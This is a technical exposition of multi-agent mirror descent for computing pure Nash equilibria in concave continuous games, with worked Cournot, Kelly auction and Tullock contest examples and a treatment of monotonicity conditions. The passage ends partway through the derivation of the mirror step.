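# Multi-agent mirror descent for finding pure Nash equilibria in games with continuous actions

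## The problem: equilibria in games where actions are quantities

Multi-agent mirror descent is an iterative method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player chooses a quantity, such as how much to produce, how hard to work or how much to bid. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of actions from which no player gains by changing only their own action. Each player repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient of their own payoff, returning to the set of allowed actions if the step leaves it. The method is appealing partly because players need little information. A firm using it does not need to know its rivals' costs, and in the version that requires the least information, it does not even need to know that it has rivals. Whether the actions settle at an equilibrium depends on the game, the step sizes and the quality of the gradients.

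### Players, payoffs and best responses

A continuous game has a finite number of players. Player i picks an action x_i from a set X_i, which must be convex, meaning that if it contains two actions, it also contains every action between them. The players' actions form an action profile x = (x_1, …, x_N), and x_-i stands for the actions of everyone but player i. Player i's payoff u_i(x_i; x_-i) depends on the whole profile and varies smoothly with x_i. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, also require each X_i to be compact, which for quantities amounts to an upper limit such as a factory's capacity. A game is called concave if each player's payoff is concave in their own action (its graph against x_i never curves upwards).

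The standard example is Cournot competition, the textbook model of a market with few sellers. Three firms produce x_1, x_2 and x_3 units of the same good, none of them negative. The price is 10 minus total output Q = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, and the unit costs of the firms are 1, 2 and 7. Firm i's payoff is its profit:

u_i(x) = x_i (10 − Q) − c_i x_i, with c = (1, 2, 7).

A best response is an action that maximizes a player's payoff given the other players' actions. Here, firm i's profit is a downward parabola in x_i that peaks at (10 − c_i − the rivals' output)/2. If that number is negative, the best response is to produce nothing. If firm 1's rivals produce 3 units in total, its best response is (10 − 1 − 3)/2 = 3. No firm's best response ever exceeds 4.5 units, so a capacity limit of 10 per firm would make the action sets compact without changing the equilibrium.

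A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile x⋆ in which every action is a best response to the rest:

u_i(x⋆) ≥ u_i(x_i; x⋆_-i) for every player i and every allowed x_i.

Actions can also have several components. *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) gives the example of an auction in which bidders place separate non-negative bids on several resources, such as bandwidth and server time, subject to a total budget. The provider divides each resource in proportion to the bids, and bidders' payoffs are the value of the shares they receive minus the total they bid.

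### Why pure strategies

In a pure strategy a player chooses a single action, while in a mixed strategy the player draws the action at random from a chosen probability distribution. Finite games, such as rock-paper-scissors, often have no equilibrium without randomising, so learning methods for them adjust a vector of probabilities. When actions are quantities, a method can adjust the action directly because it is already a vector of numbers. Lin, Zhou and colleagues give this reason for seeking pure equilibria in *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (2021). A mixed strategy would require a distribution over infinitely many actions. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that mixed equilibria of concave games are infinite-dimensional and difficult to describe or compute, while a pure strategy needs no randomising device.

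Randomising also lowers a player's expected payoff if that payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action, because playing the mean of a mixed strategy then always beats playing the mixture. *Concave Pro-rata Games* (Johnson, Diamandis and colleagues, 2023) proves this for games where players pay into a pool and share its payout in proportion to their payments, a class that includes Cournot competition with equal costs. In the three-firm market, suppose firm 1 draws its output at random, independently of its rivals, with mean m and variance s². Its profit is linear in x_1 apart from the term −x_1², and the expected value of x_1² is m² + s², so firm 1 earns on average exactly s² less than it would by producing m for certain. If it tosses a coin between 2 units and 4, for example, it earns on average one unit of profit less than if it makes 3. No genuinely mixed strategy can be a best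 response, so every Nash equilibrium of this game is pure.

The argument assumes that firms randomise independently. They might instead act on a common source of advice, as in a correlated equilibrium, where a mediator draws a profile at random, privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player gains by disobeying. This possibility adds nothing here either. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, showed that a game with compact convex action sets has only one correlated equilibrium if it has a smooth, strictly concave potential, meaning a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone moves. The three-firm game has one:

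f(x) = 9x_1 + 8x_2 + 3x_3 − (x_1² + x_2² + x_3²) − (x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3).

Ui (2008) reached the same conclusion without assuming a potential. It found that when the payoff gradients satisfy a monotonicity condition, the only correlated equilibrium puts probability one on the pure Nash equilibrium.

Without concavity, a pure equilibrium may not exist. For example, two players in a contest choose efforts a_1 and a_2 and split a prize worth 1 in proportion to a_1^r and a_2^r. Each player's payoff is their share minus their effort. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) gives the pure equilibrium as an effort of r/4 each when r is at most 2. For larger r, a small lead in effort wins most of the prize, and there is no pure equilibrium.

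### The first-order condition

The payoff gradient v_i(x) is the derivative of u_i with respect to player i's own action, with the other players' actions held fixed. If the action has several components, v_i is the vector of partial derivatives. The joint gradient v(x) stacks these vectors for all players. It is generally not the gradient of a single function, because each v_i is the derivative of a different player's payoff.

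Let x⋆ be a Nash equilibrium, and let x_i be any other action that player i could take. By convexity the whole segment from x⋆_i to x_i consists of allowed actions, so the player could move a fraction t of the way along it. At t = 0 the payoff is at its highest, since x⋆_i is a best response, and so its derivative there cannot be positive. By the chain rule that derivative is an inner product (multiply matching components and add), and therefore

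⟨v_i(x⋆), x_i − x⋆_i⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed x_i.

In words, no allowed move has a positive inner product with the player's own gradient, so none increases the player's payoff to first order.

In a concave game the converse holds too. A concave function lies below its tangents, so u_i(x_i; x⋆_-i) is at most u_i(x⋆) + ⟨v_i(x⋆), x_i − x⋆_i⟩, and if the inner product is never positive, player i cannot gain by deviating. Adding the inequalities over all players gives the single condition ⟨v(x⋆), x − x⋆⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed profile x, called a variational inequality. This condition also implies each player's inequality, which we recover by choosing an x that differs from x⋆ only in player i's action. Mertikopoulos and Zhou conclude that the equilibria of a concave game are exactly the solutions of this variational inequality.

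The converse can fail without concavity. Take a single player with payoff x² − x who may choose any x from 0 to 3. At x = 0 the derivative is −1 and the player can only increase x, so the first-order condition holds. The payoff is 0 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 3, but a gradient method started at x = 0 would stay there.

For actions that only have to be non-negative, the condition splits into two cases:

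- If x⋆_i > 0, the player can move both up and down, so v_i(x⋆) = 0.
- If x⋆_i = 0, the player can only move up, so v_i(x⋆) ≤ 0.

An idle player may thus have a strictly negative gradient at equilibrium, since they would gain by going below zero but the rules do not allow it. With several components and no other constraint, the two cases apply to each component separately. *Network Cournot Competition* (2014), which treats firms that sell into many markets, states these conditions as a complementarity problem: with F = −v, find x such that x ≥ 0, F(x) ≥ 0 and the inner product of x and F(x) is zero. With a budget, a bidder in the auction above who spends everything may have positive gradients at equilibrium. These gradients must be equal across all the resources on which the bidder bids, and no higher on the others, or the bidder would gain by shifting money between resources.

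### Solving the three-firm market

Differentiating firm i's profit gives

v_i(x) = (10 − Q) − c_i − x_i.

One more unit brings in the price minus the unit cost, but it also lowers the price by one on each of the x_i units the firm already sells.

Suppose first that all three firms produce. Then each firm's gradient is zero, so its output equals the price P minus its cost. The costs sum to 10, so total output Q is 3P − 10. Substituting this into P = 10 − Q gives P = 5 and outputs of 4, 3 and −2. Firm 3 cannot produce −2 units, so the three firms cannot all produce at equilibrium.

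If firm 3 is idle, total output is 2P − 3, so P = 13 − 2P and P = 13/3. Firm 1 makes 10/3 units and firm 2 makes 7/3. Firm 3 would not want to enter, because its gradient is 13/3 − 7 − 0 = −8/3. Both cases of the first-order condition hold and the game is concave, so (10/3, 7/3, 0) is a Nash equilibrium.

| Firm | Unit cost | Output if all three produced | Equilibrium output | Gradient at equilibrium | Profit at equilibrium |
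|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 10/3 | 0 | 100/9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7/3 | 0 | 49/9 |
| 3 | 7 | −2 | 0 | −8/3 | 0 |

Solving the equations without the constraint and then replacing the negative output with zero gives (4, 3, 0), which is not an equilibrium. The price there is 3, and firms 1 and 2 both have a gradient of −2, because their outputs were calculated with firm 3's output at −2. When firm 3 produces zero instead, the other two have to adjust their outputs.

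Idle firms also occur outside this example. Ledvina and Sircar (2011) point out in *Oligopoly Games under Asymmetric Costs and an Application to Energy Production* that with linear demand and unequal costs, some firms may produce nothing in equilibrium, whereas with equal costs either all firms are active or none is. To find the equilibrium by hand, one has to guess which firms are active and then check the signs. Three firms allow eight guesses, of which only the one above passes, and N firms allow 2^N. Ranking the firms by cost shortens the search in a Cournot market, but many games have no such ranking. An iterative method avoids the guessing because its updates push a player's quantity to zero if that player's gradient stays negative.

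### What the players observe

How a player obtains the gradient is a separate matter from what they do with it. With exact feedback the player sees the true v_i at the current profile. This is less demanding than it sounds: a Cournot firm that knows the slope of demand can work out its gradient from the market price, its own cost and its own output, without seeing what any rival produced. With noisy feedback the player sees v_i plus a random error. Bravo and colleagues assume that the error averages to zero given the history of play and that the estimate has a bounded mean square. With bandit feedback the player sees only the payoff of the action played. (The name comes from slot machines, the "one-armed bandits", which likewise pay out a sum and explain nothing.)

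Suppose the outputs are (2, 2, 1), so the price is 5. Under exact feedback, firm 1 learns that its gradient is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 and raises its output. Under noisy feedback, it might observe 2.7 in one round and 0.9 in another, even if the outputs are the same. Under bandit feedback, it learns only that it earned 8. It can't tell from this whether a higher output would have earned more, so it has to experiment with its own output while its rivals are varying theirs.

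### Regret, averages and the actions actually played

Much of the theory behind the method comes from the study of a single decision-maker in a changing environment, whose performance is usually measured by regret. A player's regret after n rounds is the total payoff that the best fixed action would have earned against the same play by the others, minus the total the player earned. A method has no regret if this quantity grows more slowly than n, so that the average regret per round approaches zero.

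Players without regret need not end up at a Nash equilibrium, as the three-firm market shows. Suppose firm 3 produces nothing, while firms 1 and 2 produce 13/3 and 4/3 in odd rounds and 7/3 and 10/3 in even rounds. Total output is always 17/3, so the price is always 13/3. Over any even number of rounds, firm 1 earns an average of 100/9 per round. A fixed output a would have earned it a(20/3 − a) per round on average, which is at most 100/9. Firm 2 earns an average of 49/9, also the most it could have earned with a fixed output, and firm 3 could only have lost money by producing. No firm therefore has any regret, but no round is at equilibrium. In odd rounds, for instance, firm 1's best response is 23/6, not 13/3.

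The pattern is contrived, but it fits a general result. In finite games, no-regret play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over profiles under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This set can be much larger than the set of Nash equilibria. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* characterises the finite games in which it contains only a single pure profile, and gives a sufficient condition for continuous games. The condition is that a weighted sum of the players' gains from playing their current action instead of their equilibrium action is negative at every profile other than the equilibrium. In the three-firm market, with equal weights, this sum is −(8/3)x_3 − (Q − 17/3)². It is zero whenever firm 3 produces nothing and the other two shift output between them while keeping the total at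 17/3, as they do in the alternation above.

The average of the alternating outputs, however, is (10/3, 7/3, 0). This illustrates the difference between average convergence, where the mean of all actions so far approaches an equilibrium, and last-iterate convergence, where the actions played in the latest round approach one. The difference also arises outside contrived sequences. Lin and colleagues cite a proof that, in linear zero-sum games, the average actions of a standard no-regret method converge to an equilibrium while the actions themselves circle around it forever.

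Someone who runs the method on a computer only to find the equilibrium can use the average of the iterates, provided that a theorem guarantees the average converges to it. But firms in a market earn profits from the outputs they actually choose, which is why Mertikopoulos and Zhou insist on studying the actual sequence of play. The abstract of *Mirror descent learning in continuous games* describes the last iterate as the harder problem and notes that much of the earlier literature dealt with averages.

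### Origins

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that concave games have an equilibrium and that it is unique under a stricter condition. He also used a system of differential equations to model how players change their strategies when out of equilibrium. He showed that under the same stricter condition the strategies always converge to the equilibrium, and explained how to compute it with a gradient method.

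Mirror descent comes from optimisation with a single objective. Nemirovski (2012), in *Mirror Descent Algorithms for Large-Scale Deterministic and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, traces it from Naum Shor's 1967 subgradient method, through his own general scheme of 1979, to the form used today, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle introduced in 2003. The 1979 scheme replaced ordinary distance with distance measures suited to the shape of the allowed set. The usual reference is Nemirovski and David Yudin's book *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization*, published in Russian in 1979 and in English in 1983 (Nemirovski, 2026).

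Bravo and colleagues combined the two lines of work for players who observe only their own payoffs. They use the name "multi-agent mirror descent" for the general recursion, whatever the source of the gradients, and call their algorithm "Multi-agent mirror descent with bandit feedback". They acknowledge in a footnote that "ascent" would be more accurate because the players maximize their payoffs, but they kept the standard name.

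## Checking that the game qualifies: existence, uniqueness and monotonicity

Players with smooth payoffs can always follow their gradients, but the convergence theorems cover only some games. An equilibrium must exist and ideally be unique, and the joint gradient must move the players towards it without changing too abruptly. For many standard games, one can check these conditions by hand before running the algorithm.

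### Existence

A concave game has a pure Nash equilibrium if its action sets are convex and compact and its payoffs are continuous. Bravo and colleagues credit this theorem to Gérard Debreu (1952). Rosen proved a more general version, where one player's available actions may depend on what the others choose.

*The Game of Marginal Utilities* (Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky, 2026) outlines the usual proof that an equilibrium exists when investors divide fixed budgets among projects. Every player has a best response to every profile because the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. The payoffs are also concave, so any action between two best responses is a best response too. Continuity also implies that a limit of best responses is a best response to the limiting profile. These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which gives a profile in which every action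 is a best response to the others.

Concavity requires the second derivative of u_i with respect to x_i to be zero or negative at every allowed profile, including profiles that the rivals would never choose.

The theorem does not cover games where the player who invests most takes the whole prize. *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* (Galstyan, 2018) describes two firms that each invest between 0 and 1 to win a market worth 1. The firm that invests more gets the market, both firms lose what they invested, and a coin toss settles ties. If one firm invests less than 1, the other has no best response, because it gains by investing slightly more than its rival but could always invest a little less and still win. If both invest 1, each loses 1/2 on average and would do better by investing nothing. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed one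 in which both firms draw their investment uniformly from 0 to 1. Against a rival that does this, an investment of x wins with probability x, so its expected profit is x − x = 0 for every x.

The payoffs in this game are neither continuous nor concave. Against a rival who invests 1/2, a firm earns 0 by investing nothing and 0.4 by investing 0.6. Concavity would require a payoff of at least 0.2 from investing 0.3, but the actual payoff is −0.3. The gradient doesn't help either, because it equals −1 for both firms wherever there is no tie. A gradient method would therefore cut both investments towards zero, where outbidding the rival is cheapest.

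### Rosen's condition for uniqueness

A concave game can have several equilibria. Suppose two partners choose efforts between 0 and 1, and partner i's payoff is 3x_1x_2 − x_i²/2. Each partner's payoff is concave in their own effort. If one partner does nothing, the other does best by also doing nothing, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. If one partner works at full effort, the other's gradient is 3 − x_i, which is positive for every effort between 0 and 1, so (1, 1) is also an equilibrium.

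Rosen ruled this out with a condition called diagonal strict concavity. It holds if there are positive weights λ_1, …, λ_N such that

Σ_i λ_i ⟨v_i(x') − v_i(x), x'_i − x_i⟩ < 0 for all allowed profiles x ≠ x'.

Strict monotonicity in a single-player game means that the payoff is strictly concave, so its slope falls as the action rises. When there are several players, it also limits how strongly changes in their actions can reinforce one another.

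To see why the equilibrium must then be unique, suppose x and y are both equilibria. At x, player i cannot gain to first order by moving towards y_i, so ⟨v_i(x), y_i − x_i⟩ ≤ 0. At y, the player cannot gain by moving towards x_i, so ⟨v_i(y), x_i − y_i⟩ ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

⟨v_i(y) − v_i(x), y_i − x_i⟩ ≥ 0.

This holds for every player, so the weighted sum over players cannot be negative, and Rosen's condition is violated unless x = y.

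The weights change the units of payoff. Multiplying player i's payoff by λ_i leaves every best response and equilibrium unchanged but rescales v_i, so a game may satisfy the condition in some units and not in others. Mertikopoulos and Zhou describe a Cournot market in which the price is a − Σ_j b_j x_j, so some firms move the price more than others. With two firms and b = (1, 20), the condition fails for equal weights. It holds for λ_i = b_i, because this is an ordinary Cournot market in the rescaled outputs b_i x_i. The players don't need to know the weights, because the updates in Bravo and colleagues' algorithm don't use them.

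### The test by second derivatives

Comparing all pairs of profiles is rarely practical, but Rosen also gave a test that considers one profile at a time. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the joint gradient, the matrix whose entry J_ij is the derivative of v_i with respect to x_j. Suppose the players move in a straight line from x to x', and let d = x' − x. Along the way, the weighted sum Σ_i λ_i v_i d_i changes at the rate Σ_ij λ_i J_ij d_i d_j. Swapping i and j does not affect this sum, so it depends only on the symmetrised matrix

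H_ij = (λ_i J_ij + λ_j J_ji)/2.

If dᵀH(x)d is negative for every nonzero d at every allowed profile x, integrating from x to x' gives Rosen's condition. This requires all eigenvalues of H(x) to be negative at every such profile. When players must spend a budget in full, the inequality only needs to hold for directions d that leave each player's total unchanged.

The test is sufficient for Rosen's condition but not necessary. For example, a single-player game with payoff −x⁴ satisfies the condition but fails the test, because the second derivative is zero at x = 0. With equal weights and a non-strict inequality, the test is both necessary and sufficient. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) states this result for games with polynomial payoffs, which are monotone if and only if H has no positive eigenvalue at any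 allowed profile.

If the payoffs are quadratic, H is the same at every profile, so one eigenvalue calculation is enough. Otherwise, the eigenvalues must have the right sign at infinitely many profiles. Leon and colleagues proved that deciding whether a polynomial game is concave or monotone is NP-hard once any payoff has degree three or more in the player's own action, so no algorithm is efficient on all such games unless P = NP. This result concerns games with many variables and doesn't prevent us from checking the small examples below. For a large game, however, we should expect a sufficient condition rather than a yes-or-no answer.

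Leon and colleagues supply such conditions. A game is monotone if dᵀH(x)d ≤ 0 for all allowed x and all d of length 1, and this expression is a polynomial in x and d. Their method searches for the smallest number t for which t − dᵀH(x)d can be written, using sums of squares and the constraints, in a form that is visibly non-negative. If t is zero or less, the game is monotone, and if t is negative, −t is a valid modulus m. Allowing polynomials of higher degree makes the search more powerful but requires more computation. Almost every monotone game passes at some finite degree, but failing at a given degree doesn't prove that a game is not monotone. Evaluating H at random profiles can only disprove monotonicity, which it does if H has a positive eigenvalue at any of them.

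### From strongly monotone to variationally stable

Several conditions in the literature are stronger or weaker than Rosen's. In the table, d = x' − x is the change in the profile and w = v(x') − v(x) is the change in the joint gradient. All weights are 1, and the action sets are compact.

| Class | Condition | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | ⟨w, d⟩ ≤ −m‖d‖² for some m > 0 | Exactly one |
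| Strictly monotone | ⟨w, d⟩ < 0 whenever d ≠ 0 | Exactly one |
| Cocoercive | ⟨w, d⟩ ≤ −κ‖w‖² for some κ > 0 | At least one, all with the same gradient |
| Monotone | ⟨w, d⟩ ≤ 0 | At least one; together they form a convex set |
| Variationally stable | ⟨v(x), x − x⋆⟩ < 0 for every x ≠ x⋆ | Exactly one, x⋆ |

Every strongly monotone game is strictly monotone, and every strictly monotone game is monotone. Every monotone game is concave, because when x and x' differ only in player i's action, the condition means that the slope of u_i in x_i never rises. The converse is false, since the game of the two partners is concave but not monotone. Without monotonicity, plain gradient steps may circle or settle at the wrong point.

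The convergence rates depend on the strong monotonicity constant, m. Strict monotonicity alone gives no rate, because the inner product may be arbitrarily close to zero. On a compact set, the matrix test establishes strong monotonicity if the second derivatives are continuous and H has only negative eigenvalues everywhere. The largest eigenvalue of H then has a negative maximum over the set, and m is the absolute value of that maximum.

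Cocoercive games are monotone, and their joint gradient has Lipschitz constant at most 1/κ. A strongly monotone game with Lipschitz constant L is cocoercive with κ = m/L², since ‖w‖ ≤ L‖d‖. Lin and colleagues note that the cocoercive and strictly monotone classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Their example is a single player whose cost is x² for negative x and zero otherwise. This game is cocoercive but not strictly monotone, because every x ≥ 0 is optimal. The game with payoffs −x_1⁴/4 + x_1x_2 and −x_2⁴/4 − x_1x_2 is strictly monotone but not cocoercive. Between the profile (0, 0) and one a small distance r away, ⟨w, d⟩ is of order r⁴ while ‖w‖² is of order r², so no κ works.

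Variational stability, which Mertikopoulos and Zhou introduced, compares each profile only with the equilibrium, whereas monotonicity compares every pair of profiles. Strict monotonicity implies variational stability. Taking x' = x⋆ in the strict inequality gives ⟨v(x) − v(x⋆), x − x⋆⟩ < 0, and the first-order condition at equilibrium gives ⟨v(x⋆), x − x⋆⟩ ≤ 0. Adding the two gives the inequality in the table. The payoffs need not be concave. For example, the bell-shaped single-player payoff 1/(1 + (x − 2)²) curves upwards in both tails, but its gradient points towards 2 from everywhere else. A local version requires the inequality only near x⋆. Checking variational stability usually requires knowing x⋆, whereas the matrix test does not.

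The names vary between papers, so it helps to check which inequality a paper uses before applying its theorems. Bravo and colleagues call a game monotone if it satisfies Rosen's strict, weighted condition, while Leon and colleagues call a game strictly monotone if H has only negative eigenvalues.

### Linear Cournot competition

Let N firms sell at the price a − bQ, where Q is total output. Firm i's gradient is a − bQ − bx_i − c_i, so its derivative is −2b with respect to the firm's own output and −b with respect to any rival's. The Jacobian is

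J = −b(I + 11ᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ the matrix of ones. It is already symmetric and does not depend on the outputs. If the firms change their outputs by d, then

⟨w, d⟩ = −b(Σ_i d_i² + (Σ_i d_i)²).

When the firms' changes add up to zero, the second sum is zero and only −b‖d‖² remains. When all firms change by the same amount, the result is −b(N + 1)‖d‖². These are the extreme cases, so m = b and L = b(N + 1). The three-firm market of the previous section has m = 1 and L = 4. The pull is weakest when output shifts between firms at a constant total, as it did between firms 1 and 2 in the example of play without regret.

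Convex production costs, such as overtime pay, only make the diagonal of J more negative, so m is still at least b.

### The Kelly auction

The auction from the previous section, in which bidders receive shares of each resource in proportion to their bids, is known as a Kelly auction. Bidder i's payoff from resource s is

g_i q_s x_is/(c_s + Σ_j x_js) − x_is,

where q_s is the quantity available and g_i the bidder's gain per unit. The constant c_s, which Bravo and colleagues call an entry barrier, works like a standing bid by the provider.

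Equal weights are not enough here. Take one resource with q = 1 and c = 1, and two bidders with gains of 10 and 1 per unit. At bids of 10 and 0, the total in the denominator is 11, and

J = (1/1331) × [−20, 90; −11, −22],

with a semicolon between the rows. The off-diagonal entries average 39.5, which is too large for diagonal entries of −20 and −22, and the symmetrised matrix has a positive eigenvalue. With weights 1/g_i the first row shrinks to −2 and 9. The off-diagonal average becomes −1, and both eigenvalues are negative.

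Bravo and colleagues show that the weights 1/g_i always work, using a criterion from Goodman (1980), in *A Note on Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points*. A game satisfies Rosen's condition with weights λ_i if

- each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action and convex in the rivals' actions, and
- the weighted total payoff Σ_i λ_i u_i is concave in the whole profile.

This holds because twice the matrix H is made up of three parts, two added and one subtracted. The first added part is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted total, which has no positive eigenvalues. The second contains the second derivatives of each payoff with respect to the player's own action, which are negative. The subtracted part contains the weighted second derivatives of each payoff with respect to the rivals' actions, which are non-negative by convexity.

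In the auction, a bidder's share is concave in their own bid and convex in the rivals' bids. If each bidder's gain is weighted by 1/g_i, the total gain from resource s is q_s S/(c_s + S), where S is the sum of the bids. This is concave in S, and the payments are linear, so Goodman's criterion applies. Without the weights, the total gain would also depend on how the resource was divided among the bidders, and it need not be concave.

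A calculation by Sonin and colleagues makes the result quantitative. In their investment game, project i pays player j the amount a_i x_i^j/(b_i + Σ_ℓ x_i^ℓ), where x_i^j is the player's investment in the project and b_i a positive baseline. They proved that this game is strongly monotone with

m = min_i a_i b_i/(b_i + R)³ and L = (N + 1) max_i a_i/b_i²,

where R is the sum of the players' budgets. Once each bidder's payoff is divided by g_i, the Kelly auction has the same second derivatives, with q_s in place of a_i and c_s in place of b_i. The formulas therefore carry over to the rescaled auction, with R now the sum of the bidders' budgets. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, use both Cournot competition and Kelly auctions as test cases.

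Players who take turns to play exact best responses may fail to converge, even in a strongly monotone game. Sonin and colleagues give an example with two players, budgets of 70 and 1, and two projects with a = (9, 4) and b = (2, 1). The player with the smaller budget keeps moving all of it from one project to the other, and the other player's investment in the first project alternates between 42.4 and about 50.4 instead of settling at the equilibrium value of about 48.4. A best response can change an investment by a large amount, whereas the gradient method can take steps small enough for the pull towards equilibrium to outweigh any overshoot.

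### The two-player Tullock contest

The contest for a shared prize in the previous section is a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. With r = 1, a prize V and costs c_i per unit of effort, the payoffs are

u_i(x) = V x_i/s − c_i x_i, where s = x_1 + x_2.

This is a Kelly auction without the entry barrier. The gradients are v_1 = Vx_2/s² − c_1 and v_2 = Vx_1/s² − c_2. Setting both to zero gives the equilibrium

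x_1 = Vc_2/(c_1 + c_2)² and x_2 = Vc_1/(c_1 + c_2)².

When V and both costs are 1, each player's effort is 1/4, as before.

The derivative of v_1 with respect to x_2 is V(x_1 − x_2)/s³, and the derivative of v_2 with respect to x_1 is V(x_2 − x_1)/s³. The two cancel when the Jacobian is symmetrised, which leaves

H = diag(−2Vx_2/s³, −2Vx_1/s³).

The off-diagonal entries cancel because the prize is fixed, so any share one player gains is lost by the other. Both diagonal entries are negative when both efforts are positive, so the game is strictly monotone on that region with equal weights, whatever the costs. If the players value the prize differently, weights of 1/V_i make the off-diagonal entries cancel again.

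No single modulus m works for the whole region. With V = 1 and efforts of 1/4, both diagonal entries are −4. At efforts of 1 and 0.001, player 1's entry is only about −0.002, and it approaches zero as player 2's effort does. When a player's rival makes almost no effort, the player already has nearly the whole prize, so their payoff is almost linear in their own effort. The contest is therefore strictly but not strongly monotone, and theorems that require a modulus do not apply to it as it stands.

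### Actions without an upper limit

Models often allow any non-negative quantity, which makes the action set convex but not compact. An equilibrium may then fail to exist even if every player always has a best response. Suppose two rivals each want to be one unit ahead of the other, with payoffs −(x_1 − x_2 − 1)²/2 and −(x_2 − x_1 − 1)²/2. The game is monotone and even cocoercive, but no profile satisfies both x_1 = x_2 + 1 and x_2 = x_1 + 1. Lin and colleagues mention this danger for unbounded action sets and suggest, as one remedy, requiring payoffs to fall to minus infinity as the joint action goes to infinity. This game violates that condition because the rivals can increase their actions together without lowering their payoffs.

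Imposing a cap C on both actions creates an equilibrium at (C, C), which changes with C. A cap is harmless only if no player would choose the actions it excludes. In the contest, zero effort guarantees a payoff of at least zero, while an effort above V/c_i costs more than the entire prize. No best response therefore exceeds V/c_i, so limiting player i to efforts from 0 to V/c_i removes no equilibrium. It adds none either, because any effort above the cap is worse than zero effort, which is still available. The same argument justifies capping a Cournot firm's output at (a − c_i)/b, beyond which the price is below the firm's unit cost.

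Strongly monotone games with continuous gradients have an equilibrium even without a cap on actions. Let r be the distance from any allowed profile x_0 to an equilibrium x⋆. The first-order condition requires ⟨v(x⋆), x⋆ − x_0⟩ ≥ 0, but strong monotonicity implies that this product is at most ‖v(x_0)‖r − mr², so r ≤ ‖v(x_0)‖/m. If the game is restricted to a ball around x_0 with a radius slightly larger than this bound, a solution exists. The same bound places it strictly inside the ball, so it is also an equilibrium of the original game. In the three-firm market, the gradient at zero output is (9, 8, 3) and m = 1, so the equilibrium lies within √154, or about 12.4, of the origin.

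### Gradients that blow up at zero

The contest has another problem at zero effort, which a cap does not fix. If neither player makes an effort, the share x_i/s is 0/0. Any rule for splitting the prize there leaves a jump in the payoffs, because the smallest effort by one player wins the whole prize. The existence theorem therefore does not apply, although the contest does have an equilibrium. Gradients are also very large near zero. If both efforts equal ε, each gradient is V/(4ε) − c_i, which is about 250 for V = 1 and ε = 0.001. A gradient method that comes near this corner takes a large step away from it, and no finite L works in that region.

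Adding a positive entry barrier b to the denominator, so that player i's share is x_i/(b + x_1 + x_2), makes the payoffs smooth at zero. The formulas of Sonin and colleagues then apply. With V and both costs equal to 1, each effort is capped at 1, so R = 2, m is at least b/(b + 2)³, and L = 3/b². The value of L is exact because the matrix attains it when both efforts are zero. If b is at most 1, solving the first-order condition gives an equilibrium effort of (1 − 4b + √(1 + 8b))/8 for each player.

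| Entry barrier b | Equilibrium effort | Guaranteed m | L | L/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2499 | 0.0012 | 30,000 | about 24 million |
| 0.1 | 0.2427 | 0.0108 | 300 | about 28,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.1545 | 0.032 | 12 | 375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.037 | 3 | 81 |

A small barrier barely moves the equilibrium away from 1/4, but its constants are so poor that a step size based on them would be tiny. Increasing the barrier improves the constants but takes the game further from the original, and at b = 1 neither player competes.

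With several prizes, the barrier can also change which players compete for which prizes. Sonin and colleagues show that if every baseline is zero, all players invest in every project and split their budgets in the same proportions. In their example with four players and five projects, raising all baselines together from 0 to 1 drives three of the twenty investments to zero, at baselines of about 0.30, 0.55 and 0.82. If the barrier represents something real, such as capital already invested, these zeros are part of the solution. If it only serves to avoid division by zero, one should solve the game again with a smaller barrier and check whether the same investments are still zero.

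A minimum effort can also keep the players away from the corner. If both efforts must lie between 0.1 and 1, the contest without a barrier has m of about 0.15 and L = 25, and its equilibrium is still at 1/4. This works only if the minimum lies below every equilibrium effort. If a player ends up at the minimum with a negative gradient, the minimum was too high, because the player would gain by reducing effort further.

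## The update: a gradient step and the return to allowed actions

A player's gradient gives the direction of a move but not its length, and the move may lead outside the allowed set. The mirror step determines the length and keeps the action within the set by solving one small maximisation problem per player.

### Deriving the mirror step

If the rivals stay put, player i's payoff from a nearby action x'_i is approximately u_i(x) + ⟨v_i(x), x'_i − x_i⟩. Maximising this linear approximation alone would be a mistake. A Cournot firm with a positive gradient would produce as much as it possibly could, although the approximation is only good near its current output. The player therefore subtracts a penalty D for moving away, and the new action is

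x_i⁺ = argmax { ⟨v_i(x), x'_i − x_i⟩ − D(x'_i, x_i)/γ },

where argmax means the allowed action x'_i at which the expression is largest. The constant u_i(x) drops out. The step size γ sets the price of moving, so a larger γ permits a longer step. Juditsky, Kwon and Moulines (2019), in *Unifying mirror descent and dual averaging*, derive mirror descent in the same way, starting from ordinary gradient descent, whose penalty is half the squared distance.

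Other penalties come from a regularizer h, a continuous function on the player's action set that is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola with curvature K > 0. The Bregman divergence of h is

D(p, x) = h(p) − h(x) − ⟨∇h(x), p − x⟩.

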